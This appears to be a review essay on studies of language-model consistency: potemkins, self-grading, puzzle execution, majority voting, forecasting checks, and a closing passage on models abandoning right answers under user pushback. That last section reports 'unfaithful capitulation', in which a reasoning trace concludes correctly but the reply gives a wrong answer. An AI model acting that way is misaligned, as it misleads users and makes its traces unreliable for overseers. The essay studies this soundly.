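The overall rate of 0.55 is double the share of examples the models misclassified, which was 27.5 percent. Doubling gives an estimate of how often a model guessed, assuming it knows some answers and guesses the rest at random. If it guesses on a share $g$ of the examples, its share of wrong answers is $w=g/2$, so $g=2w$, or 55 percent here. But the mistakes may have other causes, and readers who take all three rates as error rates will conclude that classification was the hardest task, when the models made the fewest mistakes on it.

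The averages also combine subjects with very different results. DeepSeek-R1 misclassified 9 percent of the game theory examples but 41 percent of the Reddit posts. Anyone can calculate the right answer for a game theory example, but the right answer for a post depends on the judgment of experts, who may have disagreed. The editing average mostly reflects game theory, which supplied 630 of the 791 edits.

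Generation has a different problem, because a model can understand the concept and still fail the extra conditions. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL failed every game theory item they attempted after defining the concept correctly. One such item asks for a three-by-three table of payoffs, all different, with an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes where nobody can gain without someone else losing. Many people who know what Pareto optimal means might get that wrong. One of the listed conditions looks impossible, because it requires a symmetric game in which no payoff appears twice, but in a symmetric game each player's payoffs reappear as the other's. This could have affected at most seven of the 224 generated answers.

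A more basic limitation is that the potemkin rate covers only concepts the models explained well, so it can't show whether a good definition makes a right answer more likely. That would require a comparison with concepts the models defined badly, and there are only 13 of those. The study does show that these models often misused concepts they had defined correctly.

### Would people do better?

Showing that models misunderstand concepts in ways people don't requires a comparison with people, but Mancoridis and colleagues did not measure how people do on their tasks. They considered whether the tasks were too hard, and responded with selected examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make. The broken rhyme is a convincing example, but selected examples don't show how many of the other mistakes are like it.

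If people who could define the concepts misclassified 20 percent of the same examples, most of the models' 27.5 percent error rate would reflect ordinary difficulty. If people misclassified 2 percent, the claim would be much stronger. The psychologists' individual votes could provide part of this human baseline, because they show how often one expert disagrees with the majority.

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a LessWrong forum post, objects that people also often know a definition without being able to apply it, though the gap may be smaller than in models. It also says that doubling the classification errors seems like a way to inflate them. The second complaint is partly fair, but the post halves all three columns of results when the researchers had doubled only one, so it understates the errors in the other two.

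Definitions are probably an especially easy keystone for a language model. The internet is full of definitions of a Shakespearean sonnet, so a model can recall one, just as it can recall the usual remarks about a famous puzzle. Students can memorise definitions too, so good exams ask for more. The researchers therefore ran a simulation in which a model also had to classify some examples correctly before they credited it with the keystone. With this stricter requirement, later performance was only modestly better. However, they counted a model as understanding a concept only if it then answered ten more questions correctly. A model with a 95 percent chance of answering each question correctly would get all ten right only $0.95^{10}\approx 60$ percent of the time, so low scores on this measure are easy to get.

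All the models date from 2024 and early 2025, and their developers have since replaced them. No known study repeats the experiment on newer models, although *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved* (2026) reports a related gap in them. The rates above may therefore be a poor guide to how current models perform.

### When a model marks its own work

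A second group of experiments checks a model against itself instead of using human markers. In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" to "What is 7+8?" but "False" when asked whether 7+8=15. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, measured how often such conflicts happen by having a model produce an answer (as the generator) and then judge it in a separate query (as the validator).

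"Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models" tests whether a model's judgment of its own answer matches what it was asked to produce. A model that approved everything would seem perfectly consistent if it were only asked for right answers, so three of the six tasks randomly asked for either a right answer ($r=1$) or a wrong one ($r=-1$). The pair counted as consistent only if the model's later verdict $v$, coded the same way, equalled $r$. In the other three tasks, the model chose between two options in random order. Guessing would give 50 percent consistency. GPT-4 was consistent 76 percent of the time overall, with 95 percent on factual questions but only 52 percent when it had to write in keeping with an assigned persona and then say which persona the text fitted.

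An inconsistency doesn't show which of the two replies was wrong. ChatGPT answered 7+8 correctly but then judged its answer incorrect. In another example, the task was to change one number in $4\times19+3\times11=109$ so that the total became 52. The model replied with $4\times7+3\times11$, which is 61, and then, as validator, correctly rejected its own answer. This lowers the consistency score as much as the wrong verdict on 7+8 does.

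Consistency also doesn't guarantee correctness. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues trained the open model Alpaca-30B on its own consistent pairs without telling it which answers were right. Its consistency rose from 60 percent to more than 90 percent, but the accuracy of its verdicts rose by only about 6 percent.

*The Generative AI Paradox* (West and colleagues, 2023) proposed, based on experiments with text and images, that models, unlike people, can be very good at producing something without being as good at understanding it. Science News' *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* describes one of the experiments, in which GPT-4 and other models often failed to answer questions about text or images that AI had generated. The results varied by task, and the models are now old. In the potemkin study, by contrast, models were good at stating a concept and worse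 at producing examples of it, so whether a model seems better at generating or understanding depends on what it has to generate.

Mancoridis and colleagues' *incoherence test* is close to the generator-validator design. They asked each of nine models to write five true and five false examples of each of the 32 concepts, then asked the same model, in a new query, whether each example was an instance of the concept. The incoherence score is twice the share of verdicts that conflicted with what the model had been asked to write.

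They also built an automated test from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. When a model answered an exam question correctly, it had to write five more questions about the same concept, answer them, and alter its answers to introduce a subtle error. In separate queries, the same model graded the original and altered answers. Any unexpected grade counted as a potemkin, and they again doubled the share of such grades.

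| Model | Incoherence score | Conflicting verdicts | Automated potemkin rate | Unexpected grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.03 | 1.5% | 0.66 | 33% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.04 | 2% | 0.50 | 25% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.09 | 4.5% | 0.86 | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.13 | 6.5% | 0.38 | 19% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 0.13 | 6.5% | 0.82 | 41% |
| o1-mini | 0.16 | 8% | 0.66 | 33% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.19 | 9.5% | 0.82 | 41% |
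| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.61 | 30.5% | 0.36 | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 0.64 | 32% | 0.46 | 23% |
| Overall | 0.22 | 11% | 0.62 | 31% |

The two tests gave very different results. o3-mini contradicted itself on about five of its 320 examples but gave unexpected grades a third of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did badly on the first test but had the best score of the nine models on the second. The two scores have a correlation of about −0.5 across the models, so those that did well on one test tended to do badly on the other, although nine models are too few to establish a trend.

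The difference between the tasks probably explains much of this. In the incoherence test, a model can write obviously false examples, such as two words that sound nothing alike for "slant rhyme". The automated test requires subtle errors, which are harder to introduce and to spot. It also covers different subjects.

The researchers call the automated rate a *lower bound*, for the following reason. If a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the grade is wrong, so the model has made a mistake somewhere. If it gives a wrong answer and approves it, it has made mistakes that the test misses. So the share of unexpected grades, $d$, can't be larger than the share of items with at least one mistake, $e$:

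$$d\le e.$$

But the published rate is $2d$, which can be larger than $e$. Suppose a model answers 100 questions correctly and wrongly rejects 33 of the answers, making no other mistakes. Then $e$ is 0.33 and the published "lower bound" is 0.66. The average of 0.62 therefore supports a lower bound of only 31 percent on the share of items with a mistake.

Even 31 percent is not a lower bound on wrong answers. In the researchers' example of how the test works, Claude wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, correctly answered that they were third cousins, and then did not accept that answer. The grading prompt may encourage such rejections, because it allows approval only if the reasoning is completely correct. Also, if the model alters an answer but fails to introduce an error, it is right to approve the result, but the test counts that approval as a potemkin.

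Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that models hold conflicting versions of the same concept. This is plausible for GPT-4o, which gave conflicting verdicts 32 percent of the time. It can't fully explain the errors of DeepSeek-R1, which almost never contradicted itself but got 39 percent of the generation tasks and 52 percent of the editing tasks wrong. Potemkins may have several partly independent causes.

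In *Explain-Query-Test*, Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro (2025) had five models explain a concept, write multiple-choice questions based on the explanation, and then answer the questions without seeing the explanation. The concepts came from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with 20 from each of 14 subjects. The models, which included GPT-4o and o1-preview, often missed questions about concepts they had just explained.

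In this test, the model also writes the answer key, so a badly written question or a wrong key lowers its score even if it understands the topic. A model that makes the same mistake in its explanation and its answer gets full marks. The researchers argue that the test measures a model's consistency with its own knowledge, and they acknowledge that flawed questions can cause a low score. Accuracy on the test correlated with accuracy on MMLU-Pro at 0.361, which accounts for about 13 percent of the variation. The researchers suggest that the test could rank models without an external exam, but that correlation seems too weak to rely on.

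They also found that accuracy fell most in subjects where the models had done best on MMLU-Pro, such as biology and psychology, and took this as a sign of shallow understanding. Some of that pattern would appear anyway, because when two scores are only weakly related, the highest results on one are usually less exceptional on the other.

Random variation doesn't seem to explain the wrong answers, since the models mostly stuck to their choices, including the wrong ones. The researchers rephrased each question three times and scored how often the model chose the same option. Average scores ranged from 0.85 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.97 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where 1 means the choice never changed. (By their formula, four different choices would score 0.25, not 0 as they state.)

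### Following a known procedure

A model can also know a procedure and fail to carry it out. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the solver has to move a stack of disks, largest at the bottom, from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The method is to move all but the largest disk to the spare peg, move the largest, and then move the others on top of it, using the same method for each smaller stack. Although this method is short, it takes $2^n-1$ moves for $n$ disks, so eight disks need 255 and 20 need more than a million.

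In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave this and three other puzzles to reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Accuracy fell to almost nothing beyond a certain puzzle size. The researchers then put the solution method for two of the puzzles in the prompt, so the models only had to follow it. Performance did not improve, and it still collapsed at about the same size.

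The study started an argument as soon as it appeared in June 2025. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment largely written by Anthropic's Claude Opus, made three main objections to the experiments, arguing that they had mistaken practical limits for reasoning failures.

One objection was that long solutions might not fit within the limit on a model's reply. Some models also wrote that they were stopping early to avoid making the list of moves too long. But the limit can't explain the early failures. At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, eight disks need about 2,550 tokens, and the models could write 64,000. Lawsen had first put the limit at six or seven disks by assuming that models write out the growing list at every step, but later corrected this. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues replied that the first mistake usually comes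 long before the end, around move 40 of 255 with eight disks.

Later experiments support them on this point. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro produce a few moves at a time so that it didn't need to write a long reply, but it still began to fail at around eight disks. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), models never cut their solutions short, even when they had to write them all at once.

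Lawsen was right about another puzzle, River Crossing, in which pairs of actors and agents must cross a river under restrictions on who may be left with whom. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, and the study had counted every attempt at these versions as a failure. Shojaee and colleagues have since limited their analysis to fewer than six pairs. They point out that the models they tested mostly failed from three pairs upward, although three pairs need only 11 moves. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions, however, Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with a boat for two, and it could solve the puzzle for 100 pairs with a boat for four. The hardest versions had four or five pairs and a boat for three, which leave little room for error, so the number of moves is evidently a poor guide to difficulty.

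The remaining objection was that writing out moves is the wrong test. Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and nearly all the attempts succeeded, though there were too few for a reliable estimate. Shojaee and colleagues answered that they wanted to test reasoning, and that using a tool can produce the right result without it. Lawsen's result also helps compare explaining a method with using it. A correct program is a complete and exact statement of the method, so models could state it for 15 disks yet fail to follow it for eight or nine.

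Failing doesn't necessarily mean the models didn't understand the method, because even a very small error rate can ruin a long solution. If each move is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of completing the 255 moves for eight disks is $p^{255}$. A model that gets 99 percent of its moves right will therefore succeed only about 8 percent of the time. Most people would probably make a mistake too.

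Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, showed how much of the problem comes from such slips. They used a separate query for every move, discarded replies with signs of trouble such as faulty formatting, and repeated each query until one answer was $k$ votes ahead. If the right answer has probability $p$ and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

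$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

With $p=0.99$ and a lead of four votes, the error rate is about one in 100 million moves. The system solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake, and it didn't need a reasoning model.

Voting works only when mistakes vary from one attempt to the next. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.2 at a low reasoning setting, on Checkers Jumping, another of Shojaee and colleagues' puzzles, in which two rows of coloured checkers have to change places by sliding and jumping. The prompt contained the solution method, and the models had no tools. When each move had its own query, most moves were easy, but the models got a few wrong more often than right, so adding votes on those moves made the wrong answer more likely to win.

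With 15 checkers of each colour, which takes 255 moves, GPT-5.2 failed every time under this kind of voting. It succeeded every time when the researchers had it work out eight moves at a time from overlapping starting points and combined the results. It got its hardest move right only half the time when it started at that move, but always when it started two moves earlier. GPT-5.2 could therefore follow the method much further than the models in Shojaee and colleagues' study, but its success still depended on how the researchers divided up the work.

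The mistakes were often trivial. Most of o4-mini's errors came after it had chosen the right move, when it left a checker out of a long row of the same colour while writing out the new position. GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra one. The models had the method available and often applied it correctly, but then miscopied the board. This differs from choosing a word that breaks a rhyme scheme, and also from the failure in bandit experiments, where a model can work out which gamble is best and then choose another.

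## Tests of whether a model's answers agree with each other

Voting among a model's repeated answers let it complete a million moves of the Tower of Hanoi but made some Checkers Jumping moves worse, because voting helps only when the right answer comes up more often than any single wrong one. The same condition limits what we can learn by asking a model one question many times. Another test is to ask different questions whose answers must be consistent with each other.

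### Choosing an answer by vote

Self-consistency voting samples many answers from a model and returns the most common one. Wang and colleagues expected this to work because different correct lines of reasoning lead to the same answer, while faulty ones tend to lead to different answers.

Suppose a model has a 60 percent chance of getting a certain question right, and its wrong replies all give the same wrong answer. With five independent samples, the vote is right if at least three of them are, which has a probability of

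$$10(0.6)^3(0.4)^2+5(0.6)^4(0.4)+(0.6)^5\approx 0.68.$$

If a model has a 60 percent chance of being right on each independent sample, a majority vote over 41 samples is right about 90 percent of the time. But if the chance is only 40 percent, the vote is right 32 percent of the time with five samples and about 10 percent with 41, so extra samples make the vote less accurate.

Now suppose the model still has a 40 percent chance of being right, but every wrong answer is different. Two right samples are enough to win the vote, and the chance of getting at least two out of five is 66 percent. Picking at random when all five answers differ adds another five percentage points. Real models fall between these extremes. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) proves that with enough samples the vote settles on the model's most common answer, whether or not it is right.

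These percentages apply to a single question. If a model scores 60 percent on a 100-question test because it always gets the same 60 questions right and the other 40 wrong, voting changes nothing. An average can also hide changes in opposite directions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two small models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult four-option science questions. Voting raised their average accuracy slightly, from 34 to 37 percent and from 27 to 31 percent, but it lowered the chance of a right answer on 57 and 66 percent of the questions, respectively. Voting tends to remove the occasional lucky success on questions that a model usually gets wrong.

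Voting can also pick a wrong answer when a model's errors are scattered. In *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026), five samples from a small Qwen model contained 3.8 different answers on average, so two votes were often enough to win. Most of the harm from voting in that study came from wrong answers that won with two votes or fewer.

### Wrong answers match more often with thinking on

Writing a reasoning trace affects how a model's wrong answers are distributed. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured this effect in Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which have a setting that turns the trace on or off. Because the same network answers both ways, differences in size or training can't explain the result, as they could if two separate models were compared.

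The study used Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, each with thinking on and off. It also included two Olmo 3 models trained to reason and two Gemma 3 models that were not, making eight configurations. Each configuration answered each of 1,171 problems eight times. The problems came from MATH-500, AIME and AMC, which contain open-ended mathematics problems, and from GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, which are multiple choice.

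Althoubi's main measure is the *collision index*, the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match. If $n$ of the eight samples are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the wrong answer $a$, the index is

$$C=\sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

For example, if the wrong answers are 7, 7, 7 and 9, three of the six possible pairs match and $C$ is 0.5. These are the averages for the Qwen3 models:

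| Problem set | 8B, thinking off | 8B, thinking on | 32B, thinking off | 32B, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

Thinking raised the index in all ten comparisons. This pattern is convincing even though four of the differences could individually be due to chance and the comparisons are not fully independent, since both model sizes answered the same problems.

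A model makes fewer mistakes with thinking on, and the remaining ones may be on harder problems, where wrong answers would match more often anyway. On MATH-500, the smaller model gave at least two wrong answers to 117 problems with thinking off and only 25 with it on. Althoubi therefore repeated the analysis using only problems with at least two wrong answers in both modes. One comparison had too few problems left, but in the other nine the index was still higher with thinking on, by a median of 0.12.

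Thinking also reduced the number of different answers to the open-ended problems, for instance from 522 to 339 for the smaller model on MATH-500. This is weaker evidence, since a model that makes fewer mistakes will give fewer different answers anyway. The experiment doesn't show why wrong answers match more often. A trace may remove careless slips but leave misunderstandings, which are more likely than slips to produce the same wrong answer each time.

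On MATH-500, voting over eight samples cut the error rate by about a quarter for both the four reasoning configurations and the other four. Accuracy rose by 1.1 percentage points for the reasoning configurations, which were already about 96 percent accurate, and by 3.5 for the others. Thinking makes wrong answers match more often, which should make voting less helpful, but it also leaves fewer problems that a model mostly gets wrong. In the Qwen3 comparisons, thinking reduced the average share of problems with three or fewer right answers out of eight from 37 to 14 percent. Where some samples were right but most were wrong, the vote found the right answer 9.8 percent of the time for the reasoning configurations and 14.4 percent for the others, a difference that fits this expectation but could be due to chance.

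The collision index itself matters more to anyone using agreement as a sign of correctness, because two matching answers are good evidence only if two wrong answers would rarely match. On GPQA Diamond, the smaller model's wrong answers matched 77 percent of the time with thinking on. If it had spread them evenly over the three wrong options, they would have matched 33 percent of the time.

Agreement still helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones in Althoubi's tests. AUROC, a common score for such signals, is here the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has more agreement behind it than a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). For the smaller model on MATH-500, it was 0.95 with thinking off and 0.92 with it on. On the other four sets combined, it was 0.87 with thinking off and 0.81 with it on. Thinking made agreement a slightly worse guide overall, though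 not on every problem set. Weighting votes by apparent confidence did not reliably improve on a plain vote.

### When a model keeps giving the same wrong answer

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found an example where agreement among a model's answers was nearly useless as a sign that they were right. The study used 265,000 samples, mostly from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, that 53 people had collected for a graduate course. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80 percent of the time in 77 percent of cases. That answer was right in 52 percent of these high-agreement cases, compared with 48 percent for the model's most common answer across all cases.

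At the same level of agreement, the smaller GPT-4.1 mini was wrong 28 percent of the time when prompted to reason step by step and 39 percent of the time without that prompt. This seems to be the opposite of what Althoubi found, but the prompt also made the model more accurate, and the prompt's effect on how well agreement predicted correctness was uncertain. The participants also wrote their own prompts and did not record exact model versions, and these models are now old.

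Larger models may not solve the problem of repeated errors. *Too Consistent to Detect* compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models of different sizes. The larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many, or slightly more, that stayed the same. A method that looks for disagreement between samples did no better than chance at finding the repeated errors, which is almost true by definition because the samples agree.

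Asking a different model is more promising. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B kept repeating one. However, Ding found that smaller GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain, so agreement between models can also mislead.

### Questions with linked answers

When a model makes the same error every time it answers a question, a related question can sometimes expose the error, but repeating the original can't. *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs* (Chen, Phang and colleagues, 2023) defines two kinds of agreement across answers that researchers can test with related questions.

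A model has *compositional consistency* if its final answer stays the same when we replace part of a problem with the model's own answer to that part. For example, a model that correctly gives 6 for $2\times3$ should give the same answer to $(2\times3)+(6/2)$ as to $6+(6/2)$. If it gives 10 for one and 9 for the other, its answers are inconsistent even though it got $2\times3$ right.

GPT-4 was consistent less than half the time on randomly generated sums of this kind, with numbers up to 999. In 90 percent of the arithmetic inconsistencies across the models tested, the model had answered the part correctly. The models seem to have had the part they needed without using it, but they had to answer without writing out their working. A long sum is hard to do in one step, so many of the conflicts may just be two difficult calculations that gave different results.

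*Hypothetical consistency* means that a model can predict what it would say. Chen and colleagues showed models the beginning of a text and five continuations, one of which the model had written itself, and asked which one it would produce. Guessing would score 20 percent. The largest GPT-3 model in the main experiment scored 26 to 31 percent on Wikipedia text, while smaller ones did no better than guessing. GPT-4 reached 60 percent on everyday dialogue when the continuations were six words long. However, it may have been choosing the best-written option, since three of the other four came from much weaker models. A model that fails this test is wrong about its own behaviour, but it may not have contradicted itself about the subject of the text.

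### Finding mistakes without an answer key

Linked questions are especially useful when nobody knows the right answers. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, set out the general idea. If a set of questions has some relation $P$, then the correct answers must have some relation $Q$, and a consistent model $f$ satisfies

$$P(x_1,x_2,\dots)\Longrightarrow Q(f(x_1),f(x_2),\dots).$$

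Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) give a simple example in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. Someone asks a model for the probability that Trump will be elected president and, separately, for the probability that someone else will be, and gets 0.5 and 0.7. Exactly one of these events will happen, so the probabilities should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.2. Someone who bet at those odds would pay 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if Trump wins and 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if he loses. They would spend $1.20 and get back $1 whoever won.

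The contradiction proves that at least one of the probabilities is off by 0.1 or more, because two smaller errors couldn't add up to 0.2. It doesn't show which one, since changing them to either 0.3 and 0.7 or 0.9 and 0.1 would remove the contradiction. A model that answered 0.5 to every such question would always pass this check, even though its answers would contain no information about elections.

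Fluri and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on questions about future events. They measured inconsistency on a scale from 0 to 1 and counted scores above 0.2 as strong violations.

| Check | What should hold | GPT-3.5, strong violations | GPT-4, strong violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | An event and its opposite add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | Rewording leaves the probability unchanged | 30.8% | 12.5% |
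| Monotonicity | For example, the predicted 100-metre record never gets slower | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | $P(A\mid B)P(B)=P(B\mid A)P(A)$ | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Random variation explains only some of the strong violations. When the researchers asked exactly the same question four times, they found less than a fifth as many as with paraphrases.

A system can also be extremely good at a task and still fail a consistency check. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays better than any person, by rotating or mirroring the board in positions where this makes no difference to the game. The program's evaluation sometimes changed a great deal, but it changed by more than a quarter of the full scale in only about one position in a thousand.

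Among the language models that Paleka and colleagues tested, those with fewer contradictions also tended to make more accurate forecasts. But when they built a system that asked a model related questions and adjusted its forecasts to fit together, the forecasts became no more accurate. The system did better on the consistency checks it was designed to pass, but not on others. Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, used a logic program to repair conflicting answers. The consistency score rose from 0.56 to 0.94, while accuracy on individual questions stayed about the same.

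### Newer models

The best recent models contradict themselves less, but they still do it. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) tests models on 350 logic questions and four variations of each, such as one with a double negative. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9 percent of the original questions correctly but got all five versions right only 60.3 percent of the time. The 60.3 percent figure combines agreement with accuracy, because a set counts as consistent only if every answer in it is correct.

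High reasoning effort raised GPT-5.4-mini's score to 85.4 percent but left the larger GPT-5.4 at 86.6 percent. GPT-5.4 improved on nested negatives but got much worse on questions about "all" and "some", where it replied "Cannot be determined" 119 times. Gu and Chen marked all of these replies wrong, but some may be defensible, since in modern logic "all" implies "some" only if the group has members.

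Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on a rule that links several probabilities:

$$P(X)=\sum_z P(z)\,P(X\mid z).$$

In one problem, newspapers of uncertain reliability report on whether a textile plant will close. In separate conversations, a model estimates the chance that the plant will close, the chance that one of the newspapers is careful, and the chance of closure if that newspaper is careful and if it is careless. The correct values satisfy $0.258\times0.114+0.742\times0.374=0.307$. A model's direct estimate of the chance of closure should match the one its other answers imply, even if all its answers are wrong.

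The two estimates differed by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had larger gaps, which were about the same size on average. When Potash reworded the questions, GLM's gaps mostly varied around zero, so averaging several answers would reduce them. Part of Gemini's gap persisted across rewordings, so averaging would not remove it. In all seven models, larger gaps went with larger errors. This is partly unavoidable, because when two estimates of the same thing are far apart, at least one must be far from the truth.

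One of Potash's problems produced a contradiction much like a strict gap between commentary and answer. It gives records for 300 batteries from two production lines, some charged slowly and some fast, and asks how likely a randomly chosen battery would be to keep most of its capacity if someone charged it slowly. DeepSeek V4-Pro correctly gave the share of batteries from each line and the success rate of slow charging on each, which together imply

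$$0.54\times0.791+0.46\times0.386\approx0.605.$$

DeepSeek had every component of the answer right, but when asked for the answer directly, it gave 0.6735, which is wrong. That is the success rate among the batteries that had actually been charged slowly, most of which came from the line where slow charging worked better.

But the model gave the pieces and the whole in separate conversations, so the conflicting answers were never in its input for it to compare. The same is true of most tests in which researchers compare answers afterwards.

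Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to write out the opposite of each forecasting question and answer the two together. Strong negation violations fell from 10.9 to 2.9 percent, but paraphrase violations rose from 12.5 to 17.3 percent. The drop in negation violations doesn't show that GPT-4 noticed contradictions, since it can write two probabilities that add up to 1 without ever detecting a pair that doesn't. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) suggests looking in reasoning traces for contradictions that a model notices but leaves out of its final answer.

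## Correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer

If a reasoning trace ends with the right answer but the reply gives a different one, the model got the question wrong even though the right answer was in its input. This differs from conflicting answers given in separate conversations, where the model never has both in its input.

### When a user disputes a right answer

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, tested how often a model under pressure reasons correctly but gives a wrong answer. They asked Alibaba's Qwen3-32B a question and then challenged its answer eight times in the same conversation, repeating the question each time. The challenges came in random order and contained no new evidence. Several only expressed doubt, such as "Are you sure?", others appealed to expert or majority opinion, and two suggested a specific wrong answer. The test used the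 700 general-knowledge questions in MT-Consistency, with four options each, and 700 questions from MMLU-Pro, most with ten options.

For each of the nine replies, a judge (also Qwen3-32B) read the trace, without the question or the right answer, and reported which option it settled on. Together with the final answer, this gives four possibilities:

| | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
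| Trace concludes the right answer | The model stands by its answer | "Unfaithful capitulation" |
| Trace concludes a wrong answer | The answer is right in spite of the trace | The trace and the answer both give way |

A "right" trace here is one with the right conclusion. The judge did not check the reasoning that led to it.

One case of unfaithful capitulation began with a question about where tonsillar tissue is commonly found. The right option was C, between two folds at the back of the mouth, and option D was "at all three sites". When asked "Are you sure?", Qwen3 went through the options again and ended its trace with "The answer is C", but its reply gave D as the correct answer. The user had not mentioned D, so the model wasn't adopting a suggested answer. In the trace, Qwen3 wrongly attributed the original answer to the user, so it may have lost track of whose answer was in doubt.

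### Half of the flips, six percent of the questions

A *flip* is the first reply in which a right answer turned wrong. The main result is that, with thinking on, the trace still ended with the right answer in about half of the flips on both sets of questions. With thinking off, the share was 13 percent on one set and 15 percent on the other. Li, Krishnan and Padman conclude that reasoning creates the gap between what a model works out and what it answers.

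But these are shares of flips, and thinking also made flips much rarer. Multiplying the flip rate by the share gives a different picture:

| | MT-Consistency, thinking on | MT-Consistency, thinking off | MMLU-Pro, thinking on | MMLU-Pro, thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 12.0% | 30.1% | 17.5% | 37.1% |
| Share of flips with a right trace | 50.7% | 12.8% | 50.0% | 14.6% |
| Flipped with a right trace | 6.1% | 3.9% | 8.8% | 5.4% |
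| Flipped with a wrong trace | 5.9% | 26.2% | 8.8% | 31.7% |

On MT-Consistency, a right trace came before a wrong answer on about 6 percent of questions with thinking on (34 questions) and 4 percent with it off (23 questions), a difference that could be due to chance. The large difference is in the last row. Thinking mostly prevented flips in which the trace was also wrong, so flips after a right trace make up half of those that remain. The study is better evidence that thinking helps a model keep a right answer than that it causes a new kind of failure.

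Some flips are probably missing from the MMLU-Pro count. Its 40 flips at a rate of 17.5 percent imply that the model first answered only about 230 of the 700 questions correctly, which seems too few. On MT-Consistency, 67 flips at 12 percent imply about 560 correct first answers, which is plausible. The comparison with thinking off is also a little uneven. Without a separate trace, the judge presumably read the visible reply, and a short reply leaves the model less room to reach one conclusion and state another.

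An earlier run, with a fixed order of challenges and a different judge, covered five sizes of Qwen3. At every size, the share of flips in which the trace was right was higher with thinking on, although the difference was small for the smallest model. For the 32B model, the share was 69 percent with thinking on and 23 percent with it off, compared with 51 and 13 percent in the main run, so the figure of "about half" depends a good deal on the details of the test.

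There is little evidence from other models because they rarely flipped. The trace was right in 12 of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B's 14 flips on MT-Consistency and 9 of its 17 on MMLU-Pro. For Google's Gemma 4 31B, it was right in 4 of 21 flips on MT-Consistency and 2 of 9 on MMLU-Pro. The researchers suggest that the failure occurs in models that write their trace in a separate channel. Three models are too few to establish that, especially since the researchers turned off the built-in thinking mode of Gemma, the only one without such a channel.

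### Where the wrong letter comes from

To check whether the judge had found conclusions that weren't in the traces, the researchers gave GPT-4o 100 traces from cases of unfaithful capitulation. It found the same letter as the judge in 86 of them, a different letter in one and no clear conclusion in 13. In 100 cases where the trace and the answer were both right, it found a conclusion every time. The judge's labels are therefore mostly sound, but some traces before a wrong answer were less conclusive than their labels suggest.

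The researchers then tested what Qwen3 would have answered immediately after its trace by adding the opening words of an answer and measuring the probability of each letter. In cases of unfaithful capitulation, the right letter was the most likely 84 percent of the time, with an average probability of 0.82. The paper describes this as a test on 12,600 replies, but the 84 percent comes from only 80 of them. The researchers infer that something overrides the right letter while the model writes its reply.

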